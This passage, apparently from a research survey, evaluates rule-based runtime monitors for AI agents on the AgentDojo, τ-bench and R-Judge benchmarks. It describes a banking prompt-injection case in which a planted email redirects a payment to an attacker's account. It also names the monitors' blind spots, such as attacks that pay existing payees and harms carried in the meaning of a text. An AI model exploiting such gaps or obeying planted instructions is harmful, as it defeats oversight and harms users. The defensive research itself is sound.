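The false-alarm rate is uncertain because there are only 123 harmless runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 22.0% to 37.8%. Some of these runs may also not represent ordinary work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also runs the attackers' goals by themselves as user tasks. The 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals add up to 124, the number of harmless GPT-4o runs before Kekatos and colleagues excluded one without tool calls. The harmless runs therefore probably include some in which the user openly asks the agent to, for example,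 send as much money as possible to an attacker's account. The lower alarm rate in failed attacks, 19.8%, fits this explanation, although the planted text may also have changed what the agent did in those runs.

### Two payments after the same calls

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent calls the same three tools in the same order:

| Call | Ordinary run | Attacked run |
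|---|---|---|
| *read_inbox* | The inbox contains a supplier's invoice | The inbox contains a planted instruction to pay "the March difference" |
| *get_transactions* | The list of past payments includes the supplier's account | The agent gets the same list |
| *send_money* | The money goes to the supplier's account | The money goes to an account mentioned only in the email |

As sequences of tool names, both runs are the same word. No formal language over these names can contain one run and exclude the other, so a more powerful language class would not help. The monitor needs to know who receives the money and where the agent found the account number. The rule

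G ∀p (*pay*(p) → ONCE *known*(p))

permits a payment to p only if p has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. It has the same form as the earlier rule about approved payees, and the monitor again has to keep a list of names. After *get_transactions*, the residual set contains a payment to the supplier but no payment to the attacker's account.

Kekatos and colleagues compared this rule with the general payment rule on GPT-4o's banking runs. They also tested a similar rule for office tasks, under which the agent may email only people who have appeared in contact fields, such as the participants of a calendar event. The table shows the results for each rule on its own:

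| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Every payment needs an earlier approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | The payee must be known | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office | Sending data out needs an earlier approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office | The recipient must be known | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, a successful attack was 1.8 times as likely as a harmless run to trigger the general rule, and 2.9 times as likely to trigger the rule about known payees. Ignoring some of the general rule's alarms at random would have left its ratio at about 1.8, so the improvement comes from the information in the history. But the rule about known payees cannot detect an attack that sends money to an existing payee, and it raises a false alarm whenever the user wants to pay someone new.

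The verdict changed for only five harmless banking runs. Across the 22 models whose unprotected runs Kekatos and colleagues examined, the false-alarm rate in banking fell by between 0 and 24 percentage points, with a median of 8, so GPT-4o's drop of 20 points was unusually large. The rate could not rise for any model, because the new rule raises an alarm only where the general one does. However, some of GPT-4o's six remaining false alarms may come from attacker goals that the user requested openly.

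Rules of this form can also apply to an agent's answers. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) require every file or function an agent names in an answer about code to have appeared in the output of an earlier tool call. They give an example of two runs that end with the same correct answer, although only one agent had looked anything up.

Untrusted content can distort the record that such rules rely on, so a monitor has to verify the source of each entry.

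### Where users do confirm actions

An approval usually responds to a proposal, but in AgentDojo the user writes one message and the agent then works alone until the end. Even a better labeller could not find approvals in these runs, because the user never gets a chance to give one. To see whether approvals appear when users can respond, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. τ-bench's policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes an order or a booking.

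| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs in which the user gives permission before the harmful step or the change to the data | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

Every confirmation in τ-bench followed a message that the agent sent to the customer without calling a tool, so it was a response and not part of the original request. The agent changed data in 88.7% of the runs, and about 59% of those runs contained a confirmation before the change. In the rest, either the agent did not get a confirmation or the customer worded it in a way that the search missed.

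τ-bench itself does not check for confirmations. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score a run by the final state of the database and the information the customer received. They acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking the customer and still get full marks. A monitor that reads the history could detect this violation. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the five rules would detect if the logs contained approvals. Kekatos and colleagues recommend building a benchmark that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

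### What a log should record

The attack logs also lack the timestamps that the 24-hour consent rule needs. AgentDojo's logs identify the recipient of an action in 38.8% of runs and the object in 36.4%. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event. The table pairs them with rules that need them:

| Fields | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Tool, action, object, recipient | Pay only known payees |
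| Actor, approval ID | Pay only with the manager's approval for this payment |
| Timestamp | Export data only if the consent is at most 24 hours old |
| Session ID | Trust only contacts that existed before the session |
| State before, state after | Leave maintenance mode off |
| Source, trust domain | Take account numbers only from the bank's own records |

Some other proposals record more about each approval. The format in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes how many times the agent has used an approval. If every payment requires a new approval, a monitor needs this count. The format also lists open obligations. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds the approver's identity and the text the approver saw.

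Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. For example, an approval field stays empty if the user has no chance to respond. The twelve fields also lack an end-of-run marker, which a monitor needs to check completion conditions. The replay did not test such conditions, so its detection rates do not cover unfinished work, such as a secret key that an agent leaves in its code.

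### Harm in the meaning of a text

The five rules did much worse on R-Judge, a collection of short agent runs that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. They raised an alarm on 23.6% of the 301 unsafe runs and 16.3% of the 270 safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues say the rules missed most of the unsafe runs because the harm was mostly in the content of texts, such as private information or bad advice.

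In *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), one agent publishes a blog post that uses copyrighted material without naming the source, and another writes an email in which the first letters of seven sentences spell obscene words. If the log records only *write send*, the offensive email and a polite one produce the same trace. Telling them apart requires a labeller that interprets the text, or a separate check of the content. About 29% of the STAC attacks also depend on the meaning of a text, and the rules detect these only if the agent delivers the text through an action the rules cover.

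A language model can judge the text directly. Yuan and colleagues tested how well 11 models could separate safe from unsafe runs. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 74.45%, and no other model did clearly better than chance. All of these models are now outdated.

Some harms in R-Judge do depend on the order of actions, but the general rules miss them because of how the actions are labelled. In one run, an agent gives a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without consent. The labeller has no category for granting access as a risky action, and its list of words that indicate approval includes "grant". Kekatos and colleagues wrote a separate rule that requires consent before anyone receives permanent access. With this rule, MonPoly flags the run, but it no longer does so if an earlier consent is added to the log.
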